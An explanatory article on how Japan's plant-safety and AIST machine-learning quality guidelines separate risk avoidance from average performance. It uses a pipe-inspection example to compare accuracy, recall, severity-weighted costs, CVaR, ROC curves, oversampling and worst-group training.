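# Risk avoidance and average performance in one machine-learning system: how to set the two targets and combine them

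## What are the two requirements?

Engineers set separate requirements for risk avoidance and performance in a single machine-learning system. Risk avoidance means avoiding misjudgments that injure people or cause serious economic loss. Performance means giving outputs that are right or useful on average over the long run, where a single error matters little. A system that inspects industrial pipes from photographs needs both, because a corroded pipe it misses can leak and cause an accident, while a sound pipe it flags leads an engineer to make an unnecessary inspection.

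*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021; the "plant-safety guidelines"), by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes pipe inspection among its five use cases. Traditionally, maintenance engineers check the outside of pipes by eye at regular intervals, which is heavy work and requires scaffolding for high pipes. In the use case, a camera, possibly on a drone, photographs the pipes instead, and an ML component (the part of a system that learned its behaviour from data) sorts each picture into "visual inspection required" or "not required". Developers train the component on images from past maintenance rounds, each labelled with the right answer.

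If the output is "required", an engineer looks at the image and can overrule the system if the pipe doesn't need a visit. An output of "not required" is final and nobody checks the image, so a wrongly cleared pipe stays in service until something else reveals the mistake. The use case assumes that no other safety system would stop the pipe's contents from leaking.

### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

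A miss, or false negative, is an output of "normal" or "no action" when something is wrong. A false alarm, or false positive, is a call for action when there is nothing to do. Many ML components compute a score for each image, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold leaves the trained model unchanged but flags more pipes, which tends to cut misses and add false alarms.

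In this invented example, a plant has 10,000 images, 100 of which show pipes that need inspection. For simplicity, every flag leads to one inspection. The plant can run the same model at either of two thresholds. Setting A misses 20 of the 100 pipes and raises 99 false alarms. Setting B, with the lower threshold, misses 2 and raises 990. The last column of the table is for a system that never flags anything.

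| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes correctly flagged | 80 | 98 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| False alarms | 99 | 990 | 0 |
| Inspections | 179 | 1,088 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.81% | 90.08% | 99% |
| Recall | 80% | 98% | 0% |
| Precision | 44.7% | 9.0% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the system judges correctly. Under setting A, it correctly flags 80 pipes and correctly clears 9,801, so it is right on 9,881 of 10,000 images. Recall is the share of pipes needing inspection that the system flags, which is 80 of 100 under A and 98 of 100 under B. The false-negative rate is the share of those pipes it misses, 20% under A and 2% under B. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 of 179 under A and 98 of 1,088 under B.

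Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the 9,900 images that call for no inspection. That rate is 1% under A and 10% under B. Even so, about nine in ten of B's alarms are false, because sound pipes outnumber pipes that need inspection by 99 to 1.

Of the three columns, flagging nothing has the highest accuracy, at 99%, although it misses every pipe that matters. Setting B has the lowest, even though it misses only two. Ranking by recall reverses the order. Moving from A to B finds 18 more pipes but requires 909 more inspections, or about 50 for each extra pipe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed pipe would cost, which the table doesn't show.

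### How the guidelines define each requirement

The Liaison Council defines risk avoidance as avoiding the adverse effects of an ML component's misjudgments, such as human casualties and economic losses, on operators, users or third parties. This is close to what safety engineers call risk reduction. The council explicitly excludes the sense the phrase often has in risk management, which is withdrawing from an activity altogether. Because economic losses count, risk avoidance can matter even in a system that could never hurt anyone. The definition covers only harm from the ML component's misjudgments, so a plant has to handle hardware failures, faults in other software and cyber security by other means.

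The council defines performance as producing the outputs users expect with higher accuracy and probability, on average over the long term. It excludes outputs that serve safety. The definition suits work where one wrong judgment does little damage, so a high average matters more than getting any particular case right. The fourth edition of *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) gives two typical examples, forecasting demand for a shop's purchasing and making predictions for investment decisions. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) wrote this general guideline, and the plant-safety guidelines are based on it.

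The council pairs the two requirements for each kind of system. Here are its examples for pipe images and for a system that reads sensor data to detect early signs of abnormality:

| System | Requirement | What users need | What the ML component must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality detection | Risk avoidance | Correct detection of future abnormalities under varied plant conditions | Reduce as far as possible the rate of judging real signs "normal" |
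| Abnormality detection | Performance | Alarms rare enough that operators and inspectors do not spend long checking them | Keep the frequency of false alarms below a certain level |
| Pipe images | Risk avoidance | No overlooking of pipes that require a visual inspection | Reduce as far as possible the rate of judging such pipes "not required" |
| Pipe images | Performance | Fewer visual inspections by maintenance engineers | Keep the false-positive rate within a certain range |

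The requirements in the two rows are worded differently. A plant has to keep misses as low as possible, with no stopping point, but it only has to keep false alarms under a limit. Neither requirement includes a number, so a team building a system still has to supply one.

In the pipe example, risk avoidance is about misses and performance is about false alarms, but that division does not hold in general. The abnormality detector looks for trouble that will become apparent in anything from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days. For this detector, the council's risk-avoidance list also includes getting the location or severity wrong and raising the alarm too late for anyone to act. A detector with perfect recall could still make either of these errors.

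Another of the council's use cases predicts the thickness of a pipe's wall, so its output is a measurement rather than an alarm. An estimate thinner than the real wall leads to unnecessary maintenance, so the limit on such errors comes under performance. An estimate thicker than the real wall can leave a dangerously worn pipe in place, so the limit on those errors comes under risk avoidance. In their worked example for pipe images, Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC grade corrosion as A, B or C, and their performance requirement limits the cases where the component classifies a C as an A or a B.

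Whether an error falls under risk avoidance or average performance depends on its consequences, not on its statistical name. AIST lists recall, along with accuracy and precision, among the indicators a team might use for a performance target. That is sensible where a miss has minor consequences. In a refinery, a miss can injure people, so recall belongs under risk avoidance.

One system can face both requirements. The Liaison Council observes that maintenance systems often do, because they must not overlook deterioration and should keep inspections and replacements to a minimum. Each requirement has its own level, an AI Safety Level (AISL) for risk avoidance and an AI Performance Level (AIPL) for performance, and developers build to the stricter of the two.

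### Quality in use, external quality, internal quality

The last two columns of the table of paired examples correspond to two layers in AIST's scheme. Quality in use is what the whole system must deliver to its users, and external quality is what the ML component must deliver for the system to do so. The layer below them, internal quality, consists of the properties of the data, model, software and operation that developers control directly. A team sets requirements from the top down. It starts with what users need, works out what the ML component must do to meet that need, and then decides how carefully to collect data, train and test. It meets the requirements from the bottom up, using good internal quality to achieve the external quality that the system needs to serve its users.

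AIST illustrates the chain with a self-driving car and a share-trading service. The car's chain starts from risk avoidance, because the car as a whole must not hit obstacles in the conditions where it can drive. Its object-recognition module must therefore recognise objects correctly in all expected weather and at all expected times of day, so its developers must make sure the training data cover those situations. The trading service's chain starts from performance, because the service aims for the greatest profit. Its forecasting module must therefore keep price errors small, so its developers tune the training for accuracy.

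For the pipe inspector, internal quality depends on mundane things. The Liaison Council tells developers to consider how sunlight, weather, season and time of day change the pictures, whether paint changes the colour of the pipe, and what to do when snow covers it. Drones produce blurred images, and on a pipe wrapped in insulation, the component will judge the insulation instead of the pipe. Once the system is running, the council advises developers to record the results of the visual inspections that follow from its outputs and check the component's accuracy against them. However, engineers visit only the pipes that the system has flagged, so these records will show many false alarms and almost no misses unless somebody also inspects a sample of the cleared pipes.

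Yutaka Oiwa, who leads the AIST project, explains in *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems*, a short 2023 conference paper, why a team needs a third layer and can't just test whether the component meets its external quality. With established methods for software quality, engineers list the risks, assign a countermeasure to each, then implement and test the countermeasures independently. The risks in a trained model can't be handled separately like this. Adding training data for one dangerous condition does not guarantee that the model will handle it, and a fix for a newly discovered risk will often undo the existing protection against another. AIST's approach is therefore to check each stage of development: the design of the dataset, the actual data, the trained model, the conventional software around it, and the upkeep of the system in use.

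AIST acknowledges that a team cannot always measure external quality directly, even though the scheme assigns it a level, and that a single indicator may not capture it. AIST also notes that quality in use depends on the system's other parts as well as the ML component. For those parts, the Liaison Council refers companies to the existing standards for functional safety and software quality.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and which edition is current

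A committee at AIST compiled the general guideline with Japan's National Institute of Informatics and experts from companies and universities. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a Japanese public funding body, commissioned the work. The first edition appeared in Japanese on 30 June 2020 and in English in February 2021. The most recent English text is the third edition, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), dated 20 January.

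AIST published a newer edition, the fourth, in Japanese on 12 December 2023. In August 2026, the institute's web page for the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* still listed the English version as "to be published". A brief English summary of the fourth edition appears in an appendix to the *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government initiative. It describes the same three layers. Most of the visible growth between editions is in the number of internal qualities, which rose from eight in the first to nine in the third and fourteen in the fourth.

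The plant-safety guidelines come from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The Liaison Council wanted to solve a problem that came up in interviews with the industry. One plant owner explained that, without a proper reliability assessment, the company could entrust only non-critical equipment to AI, and such equipment might not need inspecting in the first place. The first edition came out in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's summary of the revision, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, the second edition clarified how the method relates to established hazard analyses and added seven worked examples and a set of questions and answers.

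Both editions of the plant-safety guidelines are based on AIST's first edition, so they keep its eight internal qualities. They drop its third external quality, fairness, on the grounds that the component assesses equipment, not citizens.

Neither document is law. AIST describes its guideline as non-binding, and its normative provisions apply only to those who choose to adopt it. The plant-safety guidelines are official advice. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency described them as advice, citing the law on the organisation of fire services, when it sent the first edition to prefectures and fire chiefs with *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について* (2020) and the second with *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). Following them does not reduce any legal duty, so a company that uses an ML component in a statutory inspection must still meet every requirement of the statute.

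## Why can a high average score hide rare severe errors?

In the pipe example, the system that flags nothing scores well because accuracy is an average over all images, and only one image in a hundred shows a pipe that needs an inspection. Training usually optimizes an average too, so the trained model can have the same problem before anyone picks a threshold.

### What training minimises

Most developers train an ML component by empirical risk minimisation. They pick a loss function, which turns each wrong output into a number, and search for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

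R(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

In the formula, h is the model, x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ are their correct labels, and ℓ is the loss function. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. The zero-one loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from 0 to 1. Developers therefore train with a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy, which rises steadily as the model gives less probability to the right answer.

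Developers want a low average loss on future images, and they use the training average as a proxy for it. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, recalls that the two averages converge as the training set grows, if the training cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Statisticians call the average loss "risk", hence the method's name. But Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, stress that the average is only one property of the losses. A model with the best possible average can still be disastrous in rare cases.

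Every image has a weight of 1/n, so each kind of image counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In a training set with the example's proportions, images of pipes that need inspection together carry 1% of the weight.

Safety engineers use the word "risk" differently, to mean the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) compare the two meanings and find that ordinary training accounts only for probability. It does so automatically because common cases make up most of the dataset. To account for severity as well, developers have to give severe cases a larger weight in the loss function or include them in the data more often than they occur in the world.

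### Adding severity to the example

Suppose the plant counts a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Setting A, with 20 misses and 99 false alarms, then has a weighted error total of 20 × 1,000 + 99 = 20,099. Setting B, with 2 misses and 990 false alarms, has a total of 2,990. B has more than eight times as many errors as A, but its weighted total is about a seventh of A's.

The figure of 1,000 doesn't have to be exact. If one miss is as bad as c false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 20c + 99 false alarms and B's to 2c + 990. These totals are equal when c is 49.5, so B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed pipe is worse than 50 wasted inspections.

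Training can use the same weights. If each image of a pipe that needs inspection counts 1,000 times, those images rise from 1% of the total weight to about 91%.

Using the same penalty for every missed leak is still crude, because a leak of flammable gas is worse than a leak of cooling water. Varshney points out more generally that a standard loss function only compares the output with the right answer, whereas the harm an error does to people can also depend on the case itself. To account for this, a plant would need a separate penalty for each kind of pipe.

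Some evidence suggests that equal error rates can hide unequal severity in real systems. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asked 21 open-weight language models factual questions, some of them traps, and had each answer graded from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. Among the more serious errors, however, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek-V3.2 had the heavier tail.

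Using human grades, Wang finds that 85 of 210 pairs of models have nearly equal error rates but clearly different tails, compared with 31 pairs using grades from language-model judges. The human raters graded only 519 answers, from 15 of the models, and the ranking of models by severity was largely not preserved when Wang merged the nine grades into seven or five. This single-author preprint is therefore more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of how common it is.

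### Looking only at the worst cases

A severity-weighted average is still an average, and enough harmless cases can dilute a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, leaves the harmless cases out. It is the average loss over a fixed worst share of cases. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the usual formula, here with a for the share and L for the loss:

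CVaRₐ(L) = minimum over t of { t + (1/a) × E[max(L − t, 0)] }

E is the average over all cases, and t is the value where the tail begins. The second term adds the average excess over t, scaled up because the tail contains only a fraction a of the cases.

For the worst 0.5% of 10,000 images, CVaR is the average cost of the 50 most costly images. Under setting A, these are the 20 misses and 30 of the false alarms, so CVaR is (20,000 + 30) / 50, or about 401. Under setting B, they are the 2 misses and 48 of the false alarms, so CVaR is (2,000 + 48) / 50, or about 41. The formula gives the same answers with t = 1.

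The next table adds a system that flags every pipe.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 99 | 990 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Error rate | 1.19% | 9.92% | 1% | 99% |
| Total cost, at 1,000 per miss | 20,099 | 2,990 | 100,000 | 9,900 |
| Average cost per image | 2.01 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.99 |
| CVaR, worst 0.5% | 401 | 41 | 1,000 | 1 |

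A different option is best on each measure. Flagging nothing has the lowest error rate, B has the lowest average cost, and flagging everything has the lowest CVaR, because its 50 worst cases are all false alarms. CVaR doesn't count the other 9,850 false alarms. It can therefore measure risk avoidance but not performance, and a plant that used it alone would send an engineer to every pipe and have no use for the ML component.

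The ranking also depends on the share chosen. If the plant looks at only the worst two images, A and B tie at 1,000, since both have at least two misses. As the share widens, flagging everything keeps the lowest CVaR until the share reaches about 30% of all images, after which B has the lowest.

CVaR also pools every kind of image into one tail. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice in risk-averse machine learning, and as cautious. The pooled figure is never lower than the average of the figures calculated separately for each condition, because difficult conditions contribute a disproportionate share of the worst cases. If most misses happen in snow, most of the images in the tail will be snowy.

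### Why a tail measure needs severity

CVaR separated A from B because a miss cost more than a false alarm. If every error costs 1, the measure loses this ability. The worst cases are then simply the errors, followed by correct answers if the errors run out. When errors fill the whole tail, the average loss in it is 1. When they don't, it is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in the tail. So:

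CVaRₐ = min(1, error rate / a)

For the worst 0.5%, all four systems in the table score 1. For the worst 20%, A scores about 0.06, B about 0.50, and flagging nothing 0.05. These scores rank them in the same order as accuracy does. Whatever the share, this kind of CVaR never gives a better score to the model with more errors.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and show that a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. They assume that each input has one true label, that every error has a loss of 1, and that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. If the lowest achievable error rate is below a, minimizing the error rate and minimizing CVaR have exactly the same solutions. Otherwise, every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't be used to choose between them.

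Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a related result for a family of worst-case measures. In these measures, an imaginary adversary reweights the data to maximize the model's average loss, within a limit on how far the new weights may depart from the old. (CVaR can be read similarly, with each case's weight capped at 1/a times its normal value.) With the zero-one loss, the adversary's best strategy is to move weight onto the errors, so worst-case error and ordinary error rank models in the same order, as long as the worst-case error stays below 1.

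Hu and colleagues show that the result largely applies to the smoother losses developers train with, too. Training a two-class model against the adversary amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which penalizes large errors more. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled images, without generally making its final yes-or-no answers more robust.

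Tail training does change the probabilities behind those answers. Löhr and colleagues give an example where the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2. A forecast that minimises the average loss reports those numbers, but with the tail starting at a loss of 0.5, the best forecast is about 0.61 and 0.39. The first outcome is still more likely, so a system that reports the likelier outcome gives the same answer. But a plant that sends an engineer whenever the second outcome's probability is above 30% would now send one.

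The most direct way to avoid the equal-cost result is to put severity into the loss, which is what separated A from B. Hu and colleagues propose another way, which is to sort the data into groups and let the adversary reweight only whole groups. In the pipe example, the groups could be pipes that need inspection and pipes that don't. A is wrong on 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, while B is wrong on 2% and 10%. B therefore has the lower worst-group error, at 10% against A's 20%. Flagging no pipes and flagging every pipe both have a worst-group error of 100%. This method doesn't require a number for how bad a miss is, but choosing the groups involves a judgment about what matters.

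Zhai and colleagues drop the assumption of a deterministic classifier instead. They imagine five models, each 90% accurate, such that at least four are right on every case. A system that picks one of the five at random for each case is also 90% accurate on average, but its CVaR over the worst 10% falls from 1 to 0.2, because no case has more than a one-in-five chance of error. This matters for fairness, where the same people should not always bear the errors. It helps less in a refinery, since random selection spreads the misses over more pipes without reducing their expected number.

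### Where an average is enough

An average is sometimes the right measure. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the expected severity of harmful events and the uncertainty about how likely they are. An unwanted event counts as harmful only if its severity passes some threshold. He uses this definition to separate two types of application.

Type A covers predictions that can change someone's life, such as medical diagnoses, loan decisions and prison sentences. Type B covers predictions made in huge numbers with little at stake in each, such as which news story to put at the top of a web page or how much to compress the next few seconds of video. Varshney thinks minimising the average loss is enough for type B.

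Low stakes are only part of his reason. A web portal can train on billions of examples and test on millions of users, so its developers can estimate its average performance well, and its actual results will be close to that average. A type A system often makes few predictions, and its developers often can't be sure that the training data resemble the cases it will face. The average may then be a poor guide even when it is correct. Under setting B, for instance, the average cost is about 0.30 per image, or 30 per round of 100 images, but almost no round will cost close to 30. About 98 rounds out of 100 will have no misses and cost around 10, all from false alarms. The other two will cost at least 1,000 each.

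Varshney sorts whole applications, whereas the Japanese guidelines sort requirements. Sorting requirements suits a pipe inspector better because the same inspector makes two kinds of error. Its misses are rare and potentially severe, like type A errors, while its false alarms are frequent and minor, like type B errors. An average describes the false alarms well.

### Could one loss function do both jobs?

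An engineer could accept all of this and still object to adding a separate limit on misses. On this view, the mistake is giving every error the same cost, and the fix is to use the right costs. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, B is the best of the four systems, and minimising the average cost will select it. A separate limit would be redundant if B already met it, and otherwise would force the plant to pay for inspections that cost more than the harm they prevent. The plant also can't avoid weighing misses against false alarms by leaving the costs unstated, because choosing B over A means acting as if a miss costs at least 49.5 times as much as a false alarm.

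This is a serious argument, and Abrecht and colleagues partly answer it by suggesting that weights can account for severity. But they don't claim that weights are enough, and most of their paper lists 14 safety concerns, such as gaps in the data, that changing the weights would not remove.

People disagree about how much loss to assign each error, which makes a single loss function hard to choose. In Varshney's loan example, the applicant wants approval in any case, the lender wants it only for people likely to repay, and society wants protected groups to get fair treatment. The usual loss function reflects the lender's preference. A plant owner, a maintenance crew and the people living nearby could similarly disagree about the loss to assign a leak. They would also disagree about a target, but a target requires less agreement. People who assign a miss a loss of 100, 1,000 or 100,000 would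 all choose B over A, so they can agree on a limit of two misses per hundred without agreeing on the loss.

Nobody can calculate the right average if the rare losses are poorly known. B's figures are based on two misses, but chance could easily have produced one or four. Its CVaR would be about 21 with one miss and about 81 with four.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that can occasionally be enormous. Its upper bound on the error in an estimated CVaR grows in proportion to 1/a, where a is the fraction of worst cases being averaged, so moving from the worst 5% to the worst 0.5% makes the bound ten times larger. Getting back to the original precision takes about 100 times as much data if the losses have a finite variance, and more if they don't. These are worst-case guarantees, and the error at a particular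 plant may be smaller. The paper also gives an example in which one model truly has the lower CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can make the other look better.

*Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) finds a similar penalty in a simpler problem, where a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. The paper measures the gap between the shop's result and what it could have achieved if it had known the true pattern of demand. The worst-case gap shrinks with the square root of the number of past observations when the goal is the best average, but only with the fourth root when the goal is CVaR, even with the best method. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes 100 times the data for the average and 10,000 times for CVaR. The standard method, which picks the order that would have been best on past data, can leave a gap that never closes.

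The slowdown depends on what counts as bad luck. Besbes and Rieger count both the risk of unusual demand and the risk of learning from an unrepresentative sample. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) separates the two and shows that the extra penalty for an unlucky sample is zero when the goal is an average. In the example where the standard method fails, that penalty accounts for the entire gap, and each order is as good as the ideal one if only demand is random. The result therefore matters most to a company that repeatedly trains the same kind of model, for many sites or seasons.

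These findings are as much a problem for CVaR as for a severity-weighted average, since both depend on estimates of how often severe cases happen. Löhr and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that can take a short route through three hazardous squares or a longer, safe one. The short route is better on average but ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The car plans from a fixed set of records. When those contain few visits to the hazardous squares and no crash, the estimated probability of a crash is zero, and a planner that minimises CVaR chooses the short route, just as a planner that uses the average does.

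The remedy is to plan for every crash probability that the records leave plausible. Ten safe crossings, for example, don't rule out a 5% crash risk per crossing, because at that risk ten in a row would be safe 60% of the time. With this change, the simulated car never crashes, however few records there are. The simulation is a toy problem, but a plant that has never recorded a leak from a particular kind of pipe is in much the same position. Weighting the data more carefully won't help the plant, because its records contain no such leaks to weight.

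The last objection to a single loss function is that some harms should not be traded for savings. If a miss has any finite weight, enough savings can outweigh it. When one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, a change that adds one miss and removes 1,001 false alarms counts as an improvement. Someone who rejects every such exchange would have to give misses infinite weight, and would end up flagging everything. In practice, few plants can hold that position strictly, because a plant that chooses setting B has accepted two missed pipes in a hundred.

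A weaker version of the objection still holds. Suppose inspections become more expensive, so that a false alarm costs 25 instead of 1, while a miss still costs 1,000. Setting A now costs 22,475 and setting B costs 26,750. A plant that minimises total cost would switch to A and miss 18 more of every hundred pipes that need inspection, even though the pipes are no less dangerous than before. A plant with a separate limit of two misses per hundred would have to keep B and pay for the inspections, or find a better model.

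## When do the two requirements conflict, and when do they coincide?

The two Japanese guidelines seem to disagree about whether risk avoidance and performance conflict. AIST warns that the external qualities of an ML component, including these two, are sometimes hard to achieve together while "retaining the best possible result for each". In its example, developers train a model on many dangerous cases, and the model then does poorly on the others. The Liaison Council writes that risk avoidance and performance are "not necessarily contradictory".

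Both statements can be true, because AIST is talking about the best possible results and the council about reaching two set levels. In the pipe example, setting A has 20 misses and 99 false alarms, and setting B has 2 misses and 990 false alarms. A plant that wants the fewest possible misses and the fewest possible false alarms can't get both from this model. A plant that accepts up to 2 misses and 1,000 false alarms can use B. If it accepts only 500 false alarms, neither setting works, and it needs a better model or a different limit. Whether the requirements conflict depends on how strict the limits are and how good the model is.

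### Moving the threshold

Once a model is finished, moving its decision threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the model's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is above the highest score, because the system flags nothing, and they rise to 100% when it is below the lowest score and the system flags everything. Between these extremes, the pipe inspector's curve passes through point A, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and point B, with 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

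Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so misses can't rise and false alarms can't fall. The trade-off exists because the scores of sound pipes overlap with those of pipes that need inspection. If every pipe that needs inspection scored higher than every sound pipe, a threshold between the two groups would give no misses and no false alarms.

A common summary of the curve is the area under it. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) explains this area as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen case without it. An area of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means it ranks them no better than chance. If straight lines join the four known points on the pipe inspector's curve, the area is about 0.975, yet only 9% of B's flags are correct. Andersen and colleagues warn that this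 can happen when the condition is rare.

### Raising the curve

The conflict eases when a model gets better at telling the two kinds of pipe apart. Suppose a sharper camera reduces the overlap in scores, so the plant can now choose a threshold with 1 miss and 400 false alarms. This threshold gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than B. Unlike A and B, it also meets both limits, 2 misses and 500 false alarms. Going from 1 miss to none would probably still mean more false alarms, because the new model has its own ROC curve.

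Better information improves prediction in one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, which covers 4,407 patients with new chest pain, 11.1% of whom had an obstructed coronary artery. A model using a clinical score built from age, sex, symptoms and risk factors has an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. Adding a score for inherited risk raises it to 0.81. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when cases are rare, rises from 0.29 to 0.35.

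The trade-off therefore improved overall. But both areas are averages over all thresholds, and two curves can cross, so these figures don't show how much the extra information helps at very high recall, the part of the curve that matters most for risk avoidance.

### Training on more dangerous cases

Developers often oversample rare dangerous cases, repeating them in the training data, instead of giving them more weight in the loss. Abrecht and colleagues treat this as an indirect form of weighting, and for plain copies the two are exactly equivalent. An image that appears 99 times contributes the same total loss as a single copy with a weight of 99.

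In the pipe example, 99 copies of each of the 100 images that need inspection would balance the 9,900 images of sound pipes. Now take a set of images that look alike to the model, and let p be the share that need inspection. After weighting those by w, the share becomes:

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 99, a probability of 1% becomes 50%. A model that learns these inflated probabilities perfectly and flags every image above 50% will flag exactly the same images as a model that learns the true probabilities and flags every image above 1%. In this ideal case, oversampling moves the system along the same ROC curve as lowering the threshold, with the same increase in false alarms, but it also leaves the system with the wrong probabilities.

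Real models seem to come close to the ideal case. Andersen and colleagues retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using the original data and three versions with equal numbers of cases and non-cases. They balanced the data by randomly deleting patients from the larger group, randomly duplicating patients from the smaller group, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial patients in the smaller group by interpolating between real ones. The typical change in the area under the ROC curve was −0.004 for deletion, −0.002 for duplication and −0.01 for SMOTE.

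Duplication harmed the predicted probabilities much more. In a dataset of 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, it left one model's ROC area at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would score about 0.038, far better than the model did after duplication.

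The one clear improvement in ROC area, from 0.88 to 0.91, came when the researchers deleted common cases from intensive-care data on low blood sugar. But the deletion also lowered the precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.19 and worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

If balancing the data barely changes how a model ranks cases, a team can get the same recall by lowering the threshold and keep usable probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the SMOTE oversampling method, reaches the same conclusion from earlier research. It also notes that none of the 71 empirical studies it collected reports calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies.

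*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) partly disagrees. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, it finds that SMOTE harms calibration only a little and usually improves the ranking enough to justify the harm, though the harm from oversampling grows with the amount. It is much more critical of deleting common cases. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and acknowledge that a milder ratio might distort the probabilities less.

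On balance, a team should start with realistic proportions and move the threshold, then use oversampling only if it raises the ROC curve on the team's own test data. This conflicts slightly with the need to cover rare dangerous situations in the data. AIST handles that need with separate rules for coverage and for realistic proportions.

### When a model can't fit every case

When a model is too simple to fit every case, extra weight on dangerous cases can change which clues it uses as well as shift its threshold. For example, a pipe-inspection model might be able to use colour or texture, but not both. If colour works better in most pictures but texture works better in snow, ordinary training would favour colour. Enough extra weight on snowy pictures would make the model switch to texture and do worse on the rest. This is the conflict in AIST's example, and a model that could use both clues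 would avoid it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the problem in large neural networks. They used the approach that Hu and colleagues had proposed, which sorts the data into groups and trains for the worst one:

minimum over h of { maximum over g of R_g(h) }

Here R_g(h) is model h's average loss on group g. During training, the algorithm keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest losses.

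The first task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear against water in the training pictures, so the background is a helpful but unreliable clue. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. The second task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The third is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training and with a simpler method that gives each group a fixed weight, larger for rarer groups.

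| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | Worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentences | Worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

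Worst-group training raised the lowest group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered the average by 1.4 to 3.5. Fixed weights did almost as well on pictures but lowered both accuracies on sentences. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the network fitted the rarest group too closely at the expense of the others.

With standard settings, the networks had enough capacity to fit the training data almost perfectly, so improving accuracy on one group during training didn't require reducing it on another. On new pictures, though, they classified only 41.1% of the worst hair-colour group correctly, with either ordinary or worst-group training.

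Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights in the network so that it could no longer fit every training example. Switching to worst-group training now greatly raised the lowest group accuracy in both tasks, but its effect on the average differed. In the bird task, the lowest group accuracy rose from 21.3% to 84.6% and the average rose from 95.7% to 96.6%. In the hair-colour task, the lowest group accuracy rose from 37.8% to 86.7%, but the average fell from 95.8% to 93.5%. Even in the bird task, the highest average, 97.4%, came from worst-group training without the strong penalty, which got only 76.9% of the worst group right.

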